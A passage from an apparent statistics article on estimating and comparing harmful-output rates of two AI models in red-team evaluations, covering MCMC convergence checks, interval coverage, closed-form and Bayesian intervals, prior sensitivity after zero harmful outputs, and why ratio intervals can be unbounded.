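The guarantee about long-run proportions doesn't specify how long the run must be. In an early example, Hastings sampled a standard normal distribution, whose mean is zero, with 1,000 steps of up to 1 in either direction. The chain's mean was −0.12 with a standard error of 0.11. The standard error for 1,000 independent draws is 0.03, so the chain was about as informative as 80 independent draws. He then started a chain at 1.0 and limited its steps to 0.001. Its mean was 1.001, with a standard error of 0.002. The chain had hardly left its starting point, so the standard error computed from its draws was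 small even though the mean was wrong.

To guard against this, evaluators discard an opening stretch of the chain, called burn-in or warm-up, so that the starting point has less influence. Many programs also tune the step size during this stretch. Very short steps are almost always accepted but explore the distribution slowly, while very long ones are usually rejected because they land where the density is low. Programs usually fix the step size once burn-in ends, because continuing to tune it to the chain's history can upset detailed balance.

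They also run several chains from widely separated starting points. The standard comparison between them is R-hat, the spread of a quantity across all the chains together divided by its typical spread within one chain:

$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\hat V}{W}}.$$

Here $W$ is the average variance within a chain, and $\hat V$ is an estimate of the overall variance that also includes differences between the chains' means. If the chains have all settled on the same distribution, R-hat is close to one. Current versions split each chain in half first, so that a steady trend within a chain shows up as a difference between the means of its halves. Hastings's stuck chain would fail this test if it were compared with a second chain that started somewhere else.

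For years the usual limit for R-hat was 1.1, but Vehtari and colleagues found that R-hat can fall below that well before the chains have converged. They recommend a limit of 1.01, at least four chains and more than 400 effective draws. They chose 400 because it is enough to make the diagnostics stable, but settling a borderline verdict like the one in the running example takes far more draws.

The traditional R-hat has two weaknesses that matter for intervals. It compares the chains' means, so it can miss a chain that has the right centre but the wrong spread. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains, one with only a third of the variance of the others, and the traditional R-hat stayed well under 1.1. Such a chain hasn't explored the tails, where the ends of the interval are. The traditional R-hat also fails for quantities with infinite variance, such as the ratio of harm rates $p_A/p_B$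 when model B produced no harmful outputs in the sample. With a uniform prior, model B's posterior density is then highest at zero, which makes even the mean of the ratio infinite. The running average of the sampled ratios never settles, although the percentiles do.

Their improved version deals with both problems by replacing the draws with their ranks, so that extreme values can't dominate, and repeating the comparison on each draw's distance from the median, which detects differences in spread. They also recommend calculating the effective number of draws for the tails, at the 5th and 95th percentiles. For a 95% interval, it makes sense to do the same at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

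None of these checks can prove that a chain has converged. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022), which develops a version of R-hat for individual percentiles, calls diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem". This is a good reason to use a simpler method instead of a Markov chain where one will do.

### When is a chain worth running?

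Metropolis-Hastings is unnecessary for two independent harm rates with Beta priors, because the posteriors are also Beta distributions. Sampling from them directly gives independent draws with no burn-in, step size or convergence checks. Bowyer and colleagues do this for two models tested on separate prompts. A Metropolis chain can at best reproduce the direct answer with more work, though comparing the two answers is a good way to test code meant for harder problems.

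A Metropolis-Hastings chain is worth using when the posterior has no closed form and more than a few unknowns, as in hierarchical models that give each prompt or rater its own effect. If the posterior has no closed form but only two or three unknowns, the evaluator can instead compute the density on a fine grid or use importance sampling.

Importance sampling draws values from a convenient distribution and weights each by how well it fits the posterior. Bowyer and colleagues use it for related prompts and for models that share prompts, drawing 10,000 sets of values from the prior and weighting them by the likelihood. The draws are independent, so there is no convergence to check, but most get almost no weight if the prior and posterior are far apart. In the running example, most pairs drawn from two uniform priors have rates far too high to fit the data, and we calculate that 10,000 of them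 are only as informative as about 80 equally weighted draws. This version of the method is therefore inefficient for well-defended models. Hastings warned that in many dimensions a few weights can dominate or nearly all can be tiny.

A better starting distribution improves importance sampling. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) use importance sampling on attack benchmarks in which similar prompts form an unknown number of clusters. They draw the number of clusters from its prior and each cluster's success rate from its exact Beta posterior, so the weights only have to correct the number of clusters.

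Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the usual choice for statistical models with many unknowns. In these models, a random-walk chain has to take very short steps because it proposes them without using the shape of the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the log density to follow long curved paths to distant points that it is still likely to accept. It needs a smooth density and continuous unknowns, so it can't directly sample a whole number such as Llewellyn and colleagues' count of clusters.

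Most software uses a self-tuning version, the No-U-Turn Sampler. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to a model of AI judges' ratings, with four chains of 1,000 warm-up and 1,000 recorded iterations. The study raises the target acceptance rate from the default 0.8 to 0.95. This shortens the sampler's steps and reduces divergent transitions, which occur when numerical errors keep the sampler from following a path accurately.

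Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) use the same sampler for a red-team comparison in *Same Model, Different Weakness*. They tested four models on 363 adversarial scenarios in English and Spanish, with and without images, and collected 52,272 harm ratings from 18 people. Their statistical model includes a separate effect for every scenario and every rater, so its posterior has hundreds of unknowns and no closed form.

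They call an effect credible when its 95% interval excludes zero, and report R-hat values up to 1.02 and more than 400 effective draws for the centre of each distribution. These figures don't show how accurate the ends of the intervals are, but that matters little for the main comparisons. Even the closest pair of models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, has an odds ratio of 1.30 for more harmful ratings, with an interval of 1.20 to 1.40. That is far enough from 1 (no difference) that simulation error is unlikely to change the conclusion. If an interval only just excluded zero, the accuracy of its ends would need checking.

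Published red-team comparisons that use plain random-walk Metropolis are hard to find and may not exist. Even the broader family of hierarchical Bayesian models is "largely absent" from AI evaluation, according to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*. The closest uses of Metropolis-Hastings have other purposes. For example, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to sample the shared abilities of a family of models. It holds the other parameters at their estimated values, so the posterior leaves out the uncertainty in those estimates.

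*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) tried a random walk over a set of sliders, using a multimodal model's choices to accept or reject each proposal. The target acceptance rate was 27%, but no step size achieved it. Long steps left the high-density region, and even short ones were usually rejected. Acceptance stayed between 5% and 15%, the chains barely moved, and the median R-hat was often above 1.5. Drawing proposals uniformly from each slider's whole range worked better.

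## How often do posterior intervals contain the true difference?

A converged sampler reproduces the posterior accurately, but the posterior can still give a misleading interval. If the model or the prior is a poor match for the data, a 95% credible interval may contain the true difference much less than 95% of the time. Two simulation studies of AI evaluations have measured this coverage. One drew its true rates at random from the prior, and the other fixed them in advance, which is a harder test.

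### True rates drawn from the prior

To compare two models, Bowyer and colleagues kept the design of their single-model experiment, with 3 to 100 questions, but drew a pair of true pass rates each time. In one version, the two models' results were independent, as they are when each model gets its own questions. In the other, both models answered the same questions, and their results were correlated. The simulation produced this correlation by drawing two hidden scores for each question, one per model, from a two-dimensional normal distribution and marking a model right when its score was above zero.

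They then compared credible intervals with two common alternatives, the percentile bootstrap with 10,000 resamples and the normal interval (the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors). The credible intervals had close to their stated coverage at every sample size, for both the difference and the odds ratio. In small samples, coverage of the bootstrap and normal intervals was well below the stated level. Even for a single model and 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Replacing the normal distribution with Student's t improved coverage, but at the smallest sizes the intervals for the difference were more than 100 percentage points wide.

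Fisher's exact test gives an interval for the odds ratio that is guaranteed to have at least its stated coverage. But the interval was infinitely wide in 17% of datasets with 10 questions and 6.5% of datasets with 30.

### Why the Bayesian average had to be right

When the true rates come from the prior, the average coverage of a credible interval has to be exactly right, and the proof takes one line. Let $\pi(p)$ be the prior for the pair of harm rates $p$, let $y$ be the observed counts, and let $C(y)$ be the set of rates whose difference lies in the 95% credible interval. Averaging coverage over rates drawn from the prior gives

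$$\int \pi(p)\sum_y P(y\mid p)\,\mathbf 1[p\in C(y)]\,dp=\sum_y P(y)\int_{C(y)}\pi(p\mid y)\,dp=\sum_y P(y)\times0.95=0.95.$$

The first step uses Bayes' rule to replace $\pi(p)P(y\mid p)$ with $P(y)\pi(p\mid y)$. The second holds because a 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior by definition. Neither step depends on sample size, so the result holds for 3 prompts as well as for 3,000. It would also hold for an absurd prior under which every model is harmful at least 90% of the time, provided that the simulation drew its true rates from that prior too.

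So for the Bayesian method, this simulation mainly checks that the code works. It is more informative about the bootstrap and normal intervals, which have no such guarantee and did badly even though most of the simulated rates were far from 0 and 1.

Bowyer and colleagues also tried true rates that didn't match the prior. Credible intervals for a single model were too wide in small samples, but this soon faded as the data grew. In some further tests, they set one model's true pass rate at 50%, 80% or 95% and the other's at the same rate or 3 or 8 percentage points lower. The lowest failure rate in these tests was 5%, which would be a high harmful-output rate for a well-defended model.

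### Fixed rates and lopsided results

Arawjo fixed the true rates in advance. In his simulated pass/fail comparisons, both models answer the same items. The simulations cover twelve pass rates from 2% to 98%, several levels of correlation, and true differences of zero, 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations. He added lopsided cases in which nearly all the disagreements favour one model. In one of them, one model passes 98% of items, and the other passes 90% and fails every item that the first fails. If a failure is a harmful output, the harm rates are 2% and 10%, which is close to the running example.

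These are his results for 95% intervals on the difference. The Bayesian method is Bowyer and colleagues' method for shared questions. Newcombe and Bonett-Price are closed-form intervals.

| | Percentile bootstrap | Paired Bayesian | Newcombe | Bonett-Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 15 items | 62.9% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| Coverage, 30 items | 76.4% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Coverage, 50 items | 82.8% | 97.3% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
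| Coverage, 100 items | 88.6% | 95.7% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Worst-case coverage | 1.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 91.7% |
| Average width, in points | 18.6 | 26.7 | 27.4 | 26.1 |
| False-positive rate | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Power | 25.6% | 24.4% | 22.9% | 20.4% |

The false-positive rate is how often an interval excludes zero when the models are equally good, and power is how often it excludes zero when they differ. The bootstrap and the paired Bayesian method perform nearly the same on both measures. The bootstrap's intervals are about 30% narrower, but this barely increases its power. It mostly makes the intervals miss the true difference more often, because a resample can't contain a kind of result that never occurred in the data.

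The bootstrap did much better on real benchmark results, where Arawjo drew small samples from large datasets and treated the difference on each full dataset as the true difference. Its coverage was 83.0% at 15 items, 91.0% at 30 and 95.5% at 100, while the paired Bayesian method stayed between 96% and 97% throughout. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so the models probably pass and fail often enough for a small sample to include both results. A red-team sample from two well-defended models is more like the extreme simulated cases, where the bootstrap did worst.

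### Coverage at a low harm rate

The lowest rate in Arawjo's list is 2%, and a deployed model's harm rate may be much lower. For two independent samples, we can calculate coverage at lower rates without simulation. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, calculate coverage exactly by adding up the probabilities of all possible results whose interval contains the true value. With 40 prompts per model, each model has 41 possible counts, so there are only 1,681 pairs of counts.

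Consider a single model first. At 40 prompts the equal-tailed interval with a uniform prior never starts below 0.06%, so it always misses a true harm rate of 1 in 10,000. The same calculation at other rates gives:

| True harm rate | Equal-tailed interval | Highest-density interval | One-sided upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 81.8% | 98.3% | 100% |
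| 1% | 93.9% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 2% | 95.4% | 99.2% | 100% |

The equal-tailed interval also has low coverage when the true rate is near 0.5%. At that rate, 18% of 40-output samples contain at least one harmful output, which moves the interval's lower end to 0.60% or higher, above the true rate. Arawjo's single-model results show a similar problem. The uniform-prior interval's coverage averaged 94.9% across his fixed rates but fell to 81.0% in the worst condition. That figure matches ten prompts and a 2% rate, where a single harmful output moves the lower end to 2.3%.

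These misses all make the model look worse than it is, but they still mean that at low rates the interval contains the true value less often than its stated probability.

There are two simple remedies. An evaluator who only needs to know how high the harmful-output rate could be can report a one-sided bound, which cuts the whole 5% from the top of the posterior. With a uniform prior and no harmful outputs on 40 prompts, the range is 0 to 7.0%. The evaluator can also report a highest-density interval, the shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior. This gives the same range after a clean result because the density is highest at zero. After one or more harmful outputs, the highest-density interval starts above zero, while the one-sided range still starts at zero.

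Highest-density intervals depend on the scale. An evaluator who computes one for the log-odds of harm and converts it back to a rate will get a different interval than by computing it for the rate directly. If the sample has no harmful outputs, the converted interval no longer reaches zero. Equal-tailed and one-sided intervals don't have this problem, because a percentile on one scale converts to the same percentile on the other.

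### The difference is safer than the ratio

The failure at very low rates doesn't carry over to the difference. When both models give clean results on 40 prompts, the equal-tailed interval for the difference runs from −7.0 to +7.0 points, and any small true difference lies inside it. Here is the exact coverage at several pairs of harm rates, for the posterior interval with uniform priors and for Newcombe's interval:

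| True harm rates, A and B | Posterior interval | Newcombe's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% and 2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5% and 5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 10% and 10% | 96% | 96% |
| 10% and 1% | 97.7% | 97.0% |

The percentile bootstrap interval covers the true difference about 91% of the time at the last pair of rates. At rates of 2% and 1%, its coverage can't exceed 70%, while the posterior interval's is above 99%.

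The posterior interval's coverage falls slightly below 95% at some pairs of true harm rates. Suppose model A's rate is 7.1% and model B's is practically zero. Then 5.3% of the time, neither model's sample contains a harmful output, and the interval ends at 7.0 points, below the true difference. Coverage is therefore no more than 94.7%. This miss is in the dangerous direction, because it makes model A look safer relative to model B than it is, but the upper end is only a tenth of a point too low.

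Intervals for the ratio of harm rates can miss the true value most of the time. Suppose model A's harm rate is 1% and model B's is 0.01%, so the true ratio is 100. The most likely result is that neither model gives a harmful output, and the equal-tailed interval for the ratio then runs from about 1/38 to 38. If model A gives one harmful output and model B gives none, the upper end rises to a little under 80, still below 100. The interval contains 100 only if model A gives at least two harmful outputs and model B gives none, which happens 6% of the time. In the other 94% of evaluations, the interval understates how much worse model A is.

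The uniform prior causes this. It assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a harm rate between 0% and 0.01%, and 40 prompts with no harmful outputs barely change that. With the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near zero, coverage at this pair of rates is over 99%.

Agresti and Min (2005), in *Frequentist Performance of Bayesian Confidence Intervals for Comparing Proportions*, studied how often posterior intervals contain the true difference, ratio or odds ratio. They recommend the Jeffreys prior to protect against very poor coverage when the true effect is large. For the two ratios, they also prefer equal-tailed intervals to highest-density ones, because equal-tailed results don't depend on the scale or on which model is in the denominator.

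### Closed-form intervals do about as well

Score intervals need neither a prior nor a sampler. Newcombe's interval for a difference combines two Wilson intervals. Write $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ for the observed shares of harmful outputs, and let the Wilson intervals run from $l_A$ to $u_A$ and from $l_B$ to $u_B$. The ends of Newcombe's interval are

$$\hat p_A-\hat p_B-\sqrt{(\hat p_A-l_A)^2+(u_B-\hat p_B)^2}\quad\text{and}\quad \hat p_A-\hat p_B+\sqrt{(u_A-\hat p_A)^2+(\hat p_B-l_B)^2}.$$

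The lower end combines the two ways in which the true difference could be smaller than the observed one, which are a lower rate for model A and a higher rate for model B. In the running example, the Wilson intervals are 4.0% to 23.1% for model A and 0% to 8.8% for model B. The lower end is

$$0.100-\sqrt{0.060^2+0.088^2}=-0.006,$$

and the upper end is 0.231. Model B's clean result contributes most of the uncertainty at the lower end.

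A second method is even simpler. Agresti and Caffo (2000), in *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions*, add one harmful and one harmless output to each sample and then use the textbook normal formula. A third, the Miettinen-Nurminen interval, keeps every difference that a score test doesn't reject. For each candidate difference, the test calculates the standard error from the best-fitting pair of rates that differ by exactly that amount. These are the results for 4 in 40 against 0 in 40:

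| Method | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Posterior, uniform priors | −0.2 to 21.3 |
| Newcombe | −0.6 to 23.1 |
| Agresti-Caffo | −1.3 to 20.3 |
| Miettinen-Nurminen | 0.7 to 23.2 |
| Textbook normal | 0.7 to 19.3 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 2.5 to 20.0 |

The first three intervals include zero and the others exclude it. A medical example from Fagerland and colleagues is just as sensitive to the choice of method. In a trial of epinephrine for children in cardiac arrest, 7 of 34 patients on the standard dose survived for 24 hours, against 1 of 34 on a high dose. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.054, and a less conservative exact test gives 0.028. Data are best described as borderline when the verdict depends on which reasonable method the analyst picked.

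Fagerland and colleagues' coverage results give some reason to trust the intervals that include zero. With 40 observations in each group, the Agresti-Caffo, Newcombe and Miettinen-Nurminen intervals perform almost equally well in most cases. When a rate is close to 0 or 1, however, the Miettinen-Nurminen interval's coverage can be somewhat below its stated level. None of the three does particularly well in small samples when both rates are near 0 or both are near 1. They judge the Agresti-Caffo interval acceptable in those cases at about 30 observations per group and Newcombe's at about 40. The textbook normal interval generally needs about 100.

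Exact methods provide a strict coverage guarantee. The Clopper-Pearson interval for a single rate has at least its stated coverage at every true rate. In Arawjo's simulations, its worst-case coverage was 95.0%, compared with 90.8% for the Wilson interval, but the Clopper-Pearson interval was about 10% wider. Exact intervals for a difference also exist, though Fagerland and colleagues show that some can be very conservative.

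When both models get the same prompts, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval. It uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. Let $a$ be the number of prompts on which only model A was harmful, $b$ the number on which only model B was, and $N$ the total. With $\tilde p_a=(a+1)/(N+2)$ and $\tilde p_b=(b+1)/(N+2)$, the interval is

$$\tilde p_a-\tilde p_b\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_a+\tilde p_b-(\tilde p_a-\tilde p_b)^2}{N+2}}.$$

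If the 40 prompts in the running example were shared, then $a=4$ and $b=0$, and the interval is −1.5 to 20.6 points.

Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval to the paired Bayesian one because it has better worst-case coverage, gives fewer false positives and takes much less time to compute. The time hardly matters, since the Bayesian method takes about five milliseconds. Chance could also explain part of the gap in worst-case coverage, which was 91.7% for Bonett-Price and 89.0% for the Bayesian method. Arawjo simulated 300 datasets per condition, so these figures correspond to 25 and 33 misses, where 95% coverage would give 15 on average. If several hundred conditions all had exactly 95% coverage, the worst would typically show 26 misses or more. The Bonett-Price result is therefore compatible with 95% coverage in every condition, while the Bayesian method probably falls short in at least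 one. The Bayesian method does detect real differences slightly more often, though, in 24.4% of cases against 20.4%.

Arawjo also tested a May-Johnson interval with a minimum width. It was about 20% narrower than either of these, and its coverage averaged 96.2%, but he rejected it because coverage fell to 80% in the worst condition.

### Why does the paired Bayesian method get worse with more data?

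The paired Bayesian method's coverage improves as the sample grows, falling from 98.6% at 15 items to 95.7% at 100, close to the intended 95%. However, Arawjo reports that the method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, which is outside the range that Bowyer and colleagues tested. Similarly, the false-positive rate of a Bayesian test for paired results in the same study rises from 2.1% at 20 items to 9.4% at 100, when it should be about 5%.

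More data shouldn't have this effect on an exact posterior. As the sample grows, the prior matters less and a credible interval's coverage normally approaches its stated level, provided the model can describe the data. This model can fit almost any pattern of paired results. It has three unknowns, the two pass rates and a correlation, and paired results have three free probabilities, because the probabilities of the four possible outcomes per question add up to one.

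The likely cause is the method's use of importance sampling to compute the posterior. This is an inference from Bowyer and colleagues' published code, not a finding of Arawjo's. As the sample grows, the posterior occupies a smaller part of the prior's range, so fewer of the 10,000 draws from the prior fall within it. For two independent rates, those draws are equivalent to about 80 equally weighted draws at the running example's counts, but only about 10 with 160 prompts per model and the same shares of harmful outputs. The third unknown usually reduces the equivalent number of draws further.

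An interval based on so few draws tends to be too narrow. Even the full range of ten independent draws contains only 9/11 (82%) of the posterior on average, so a nominal 95% interval will miss the true difference too often.

A second possible cause is that the code uses an approximate formula for the two-dimensional normal distribution. The interval narrows as the data grow but the formula's errors don't shrink, so the same error could matter more in a large sample. Rerunning the method with a million draws would help tell the two explanations apart. If coverage recovered, the shortage of draws was the cause. A well-checked Metropolis-Hastings chain that used the same approximate formula would also work, because it draws mostly from where the posterior is high instead of from the whole prior.

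### How much does the sampler contribute?

For two independent samples, a Metropolis-Hastings chain that has run long enough gives the same interval as direct sampling, so the choice of sampler doesn't affect coverage. If the chain stops too early or gets stuck, its interval will have different coverage, and the guarantees for the exact posterior don't apply.

With 40 prompts per model, Newcombe's closed-form interval and the posterior interval include zero for the same low counts. If model B has no harmful outputs, both include zero when model A has at most four. The limit for model A rises to six if model B has one and to seven if model B has two. Newcombe's formula uses no posterior or sampling, so neither can explain its good coverage.

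The successful methods all shift the estimated rates slightly away from zero. The Agresti-Caffo method estimates the two rates in the running example as 5/42 and 1/42, which are the posterior means under uniform priors. Jin, Thulin and Larsson (2017), in *Approximate Bayesianity of Frequentist Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, point out that the 95% Wilson interval is also centred on a posterior mean, under a Beta(1.92, 1.92) prior. All of these methods therefore allow for a harm rate above zero even when a model produces no harmful outputs in the sample.

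The Bayesian bootstrap produces posterior draws but lacks this adjustment. In Arawjo's paired comparisons, its intervals had an average coverage of 77.1%, slightly below the ordinary bootstrap's 78.1%, and in the worst condition they never contained the true difference. It also falsely detected a difference between equally good models 27.9% of the time.

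## What happens when one model gave no harmful output?

A posterior interval depends on its prior, and strongly so when one model gave no harmful output. The uniform and Jeffreys priors, both standard choices, give nearly the same intervals when each model has produced plenty of harmful outputs. When one model gave 4 harmful outputs in 40 and the other gave 0 in 40, only one of the two priors gives an interval for the difference that includes zero, and the upper limits for the ratio differ by a factor of about 45. Except where a source is named, the figures below are approximate calculations for the running example.

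### Two default priors, two verdicts

A Beta($a$, $b$) prior works like earlier data containing $a$ harmful and $b$ harmless outputs. Model B's 40 harmless outputs add 40 to the second number and leave the first unchanged, so its posterior is Beta($a$, $b+40$). For rates near zero, the posterior density is proportional to $p^{a-1}$, like the prior's. It is flat there under the uniform prior ($a=1$) and infinite at zero under the Jeffreys prior ($a=1/2$). The data rule out high rates but don't distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

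| Model B's harm rate after 0 in 40 | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Posterior median | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| Probability that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 7% |

Statisticians call this the zero-numerator problem. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. Under a uniform prior, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 1.8%. Under symmetric Beta($a$, $a$) priors, the bound approaches zero as $a$ does. They conclude that such an analysis can't count as objective when respectable default priors give such different results.

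The comparison of the two models is also sensitive to the prior. The posterior probability that model B is the worse one is 0.0275 under uniform priors and about 0.013 under Jeffreys priors. Because only the first exceeds 0.025, the 95% equal-tailed interval for the difference includes zero under uniform priors (−0.2 to 21.3 percentage points) but not under Jeffreys priors (about 1.2 to 21.1). The lower end moves by less than 1.5 points, but that is enough to change the conclusion about whether the models differ.

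A third pair of priors gives a more cautious answer. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Altham that Fisher's exact test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with Beta(1,0) and Beta(0,1) priors. Under these priors, model A in the running example is almost certainly harmless and model B almost certainly harmful, which is the opposite of what the evaluator then sees. The posterior probability that model B is worse is 0.058, which equals the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test.

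Here is the probability that model B has the higher harmful-output rate, under each pair of priors and for different results from model A. Model B gave no harmful output in any of these cases.

| Model A's harmful outputs in 40 | Fisher-equivalent priors | Uniform priors | Jeffreys priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
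| 6 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

When one model gave no harmful output, the other must have given at least four for the 95% interval to exclude zero with Jeffreys priors, five with uniform priors and six with the Fisher-equivalent pair.

### What a flat prior implies about a contrast

A prior that is flat for each rate isn't flat for their difference. Picture the two rates as a point in a square with sides of length one. Under independent uniform priors, every point is equally likely. Pairs with the same difference $d$ lie on a diagonal line, which is longest at $d=0$ and shrinks to nothing at the corners where $d$ is 1 or −1. The implied prior density for the difference is therefore a triangle,

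$$f(d)=1-|d|,\qquad -1\le d\le 1.$$

The triangular prior peaks at zero, so it slightly favours small differences over large ones, but it is very broad. Under it, the probability that the two harm rates are within 10 percentage points of each other is only 19%, and the average gap is 33 points. Few evaluators comparing two well-defended models would expect differences that large.

The same two priors also imply a prior on the ratio of the rates. They give a 50% chance that the rates are within a factor of two of each other, and a 0.5% chance that model A's rate is more than 100 times model B's. Jeffreys priors raise the latter to about 4% because they put more weight on rates near zero. An evaluator who picks a default prior for each rate separately may not realise that this also sets the probability of extreme ratios, and much of that prior's influence remains when one model gives no harmful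 output.

### The ratio after a clean result

The posterior mean of the ratio $p_A/p_B$ is infinite under both defaults. The two rates are independent, so the mean of the ratio is model A's mean rate multiplied by the mean of $1/p_B$. For a Beta($a$, $b$) distribution,

$$E\left[\frac1p\right]=\frac{a+b-1}{a-1}\quad\text{if } a>1,$$

and the mean is infinite otherwise, because the density doesn't fall quickly enough near zero to offset the growth of $1/p$. After a clean result, $a$ is still 1 or 1/2. A single harmful output from model B would raise it to 2 or 1.5 and make the mean finite.

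Percentiles still exist. For the uniform case there is a simple formula that works when both rates are small. The ratio is below $r$ when $p_B$ is above $p_A/r$, and under model B's posterior this has probability $(1-p_A/r)^{41}$, or roughly $e^{-40p_A/r}$. Model A's posterior density is proportional to $p_A^4(1-p_A)^{36}$, or roughly $p_A^4e^{-40p_A}$. Averaging the first expression over the second gives

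$$P(\text{ratio}<r)\approx\frac{\int_0^\infty p^4e^{-40p(1+1/r)}\,dp}{\int_0^\infty p^4e^{-40p}\,dp}=\left(\frac{r}{1+r}\right)^5.$$

Setting this to 0.025 and 0.975 gives an interval from 0.92 to 197, close to the interval from 0.97 to 192 that a sampler finds without the approximation.

| Running example | Uniform priors | Jeffreys priors |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | 6.7 | 18 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.97 to 192 | 1.3 to 8,600 |
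| 95% interval for the odds ratio | 0.96 to 220 | 1.3 to 9,800 |
| Upper end for the ratio if model B had given 1 in 40 | 21 | 42 |

The intervals' upper ends come mostly from the prior. For large $r$, the probability that the ratio exceeds $r$ is about $5/r$ with uniform priors and about $2.3/\sqrt r$ with Jeffreys priors. To halve that probability, $r$ has to double with uniform priors and quadruple with Jeffreys priors. The probability falls as $r^{-a}$, where $a$ is the prior's parameter, which doesn't change when a model gives no harmful output.

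One harmful output from model B would lower the two upper ends to 21 and 42, which are at least the same order of magnitude. The ratio is therefore very sensitive to a single label, including one the judge got wrong.

The odds ratio has the same problem because odds and rates are almost equal when both are low. Having one event instead of none may not help much. In the epinephrine trial that Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed, one patient in the high-dose group survived, and the published odds ratio for death was 8.6, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 397. Bootstrap intervals can be far wider. Bowyer and colleagues had to clip some of theirs for the odds ratio because the widths reached about $10^{14}$.

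### Why can't a ratio interval always be finite?

Fieller's problem, which the statistician E. C. Fieller worked on from the 1930s, is to find a confidence interval for the ratio of two means when the denominator might be zero. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007) explain his solution with a picture in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*. Their picture has the estimated denominator on the horizontal axis and the estimated numerator on the vertical axis, so the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. An ellipse around the point shows the uncertainty in both estimates. The confidence set contains the slope of every line from the origin that touches the ellipse.

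If the ellipse doesn't touch the vertical axis, the slopes form a finite interval. If it crosses the axis, some lines are arbitrarily steep, so the set of ratios is unbounded. If it contains the origin, every ratio is compatible with the data. A finite interval in the last two cases overstates how precisely the data determine the ratio, but researchers often find the unbounded results strange and use other methods to avoid them.

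Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables and Related Models*, proved that for certain parameters no confidence interval can have both a positive confidence level and a finite expected length. Koschat (1987), in *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution*, proved a similar result for the ratio of two normal means. Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended these results to a much wider class of models, including ones with discrete data such as counts. A method that always gives a bounded interval for such a ratio has worst-case coverage of zero, and this includes bootstrap methods whose intervals are always bounded.

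If a method gives a finite interval for the ratio of model A's harmful-output rate to model B's for every possible result, its coverage can be arbitrarily close to zero. With 40 prompts per model, there are 41 possible results in which model B gives no harmful output. Let $M$ be the largest upper end of the intervals for those results. Suppose model A's true rate is 10% and model B's true rate, $p_B$, is low enough that the true ratio exceeds $M$. The interval then misses the true ratio whenever model B gives no harmful output, which happens with probability $(1-p_B)^{40}$. This probability approaches one as $p_B$ falls, so coverage approaches zero.

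Credible intervals for the ratio are always finite under the uniform and Jeffreys priors, so the proof applies to both. Intervals from uniform priors already fail at a true ratio of 100, as shown earlier. Jeffreys intervals still have about 98% coverage at rates of 10% and 0.01%, a ratio of 1,000. But if model B's rate is one in a million, the ratio is 100,000, and the Jeffreys interval misses it almost every time too. How much this matters depends on whether such ratios are plausible for the models being compared. A ratio of 1,000 isn't absurd when one model is lightly protected and the other has strong filters.

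Reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite doesn't solve the problem. Tsao (1998) found that, under some conditions, the minimum coverage among the finite intervals is zero. An evaluator who omits the ratio whenever one model gives no harmful output, and publishes it otherwise, is making the same kind of selection.

A method that allows infinite upper ends can be honest. When the rates are low and the models had equal numbers of prompts, each harmful output comes from model A with probability $r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the true ratio. The probability that all four come from model A is

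$$\left(\frac{r}{1+r}\right)^4.$$

This falls below 2.5% when $r$ is under 0.66, so a 95% interval leaves out those values. Larger values of $r$ only make the observed result more likely, so the interval runs from 0.66 to infinity. The posterior formula under uniform priors is the same except that it has a fifth power instead of a fourth, so those priors act as if model A had given one more harmful output than it did. Fisher's exact interval for the odds ratio has no upper limit for the same reason. Its infinite widths were awkward to plot in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, but they are part of why its coverage is guaranteed.

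### The dispute over default priors

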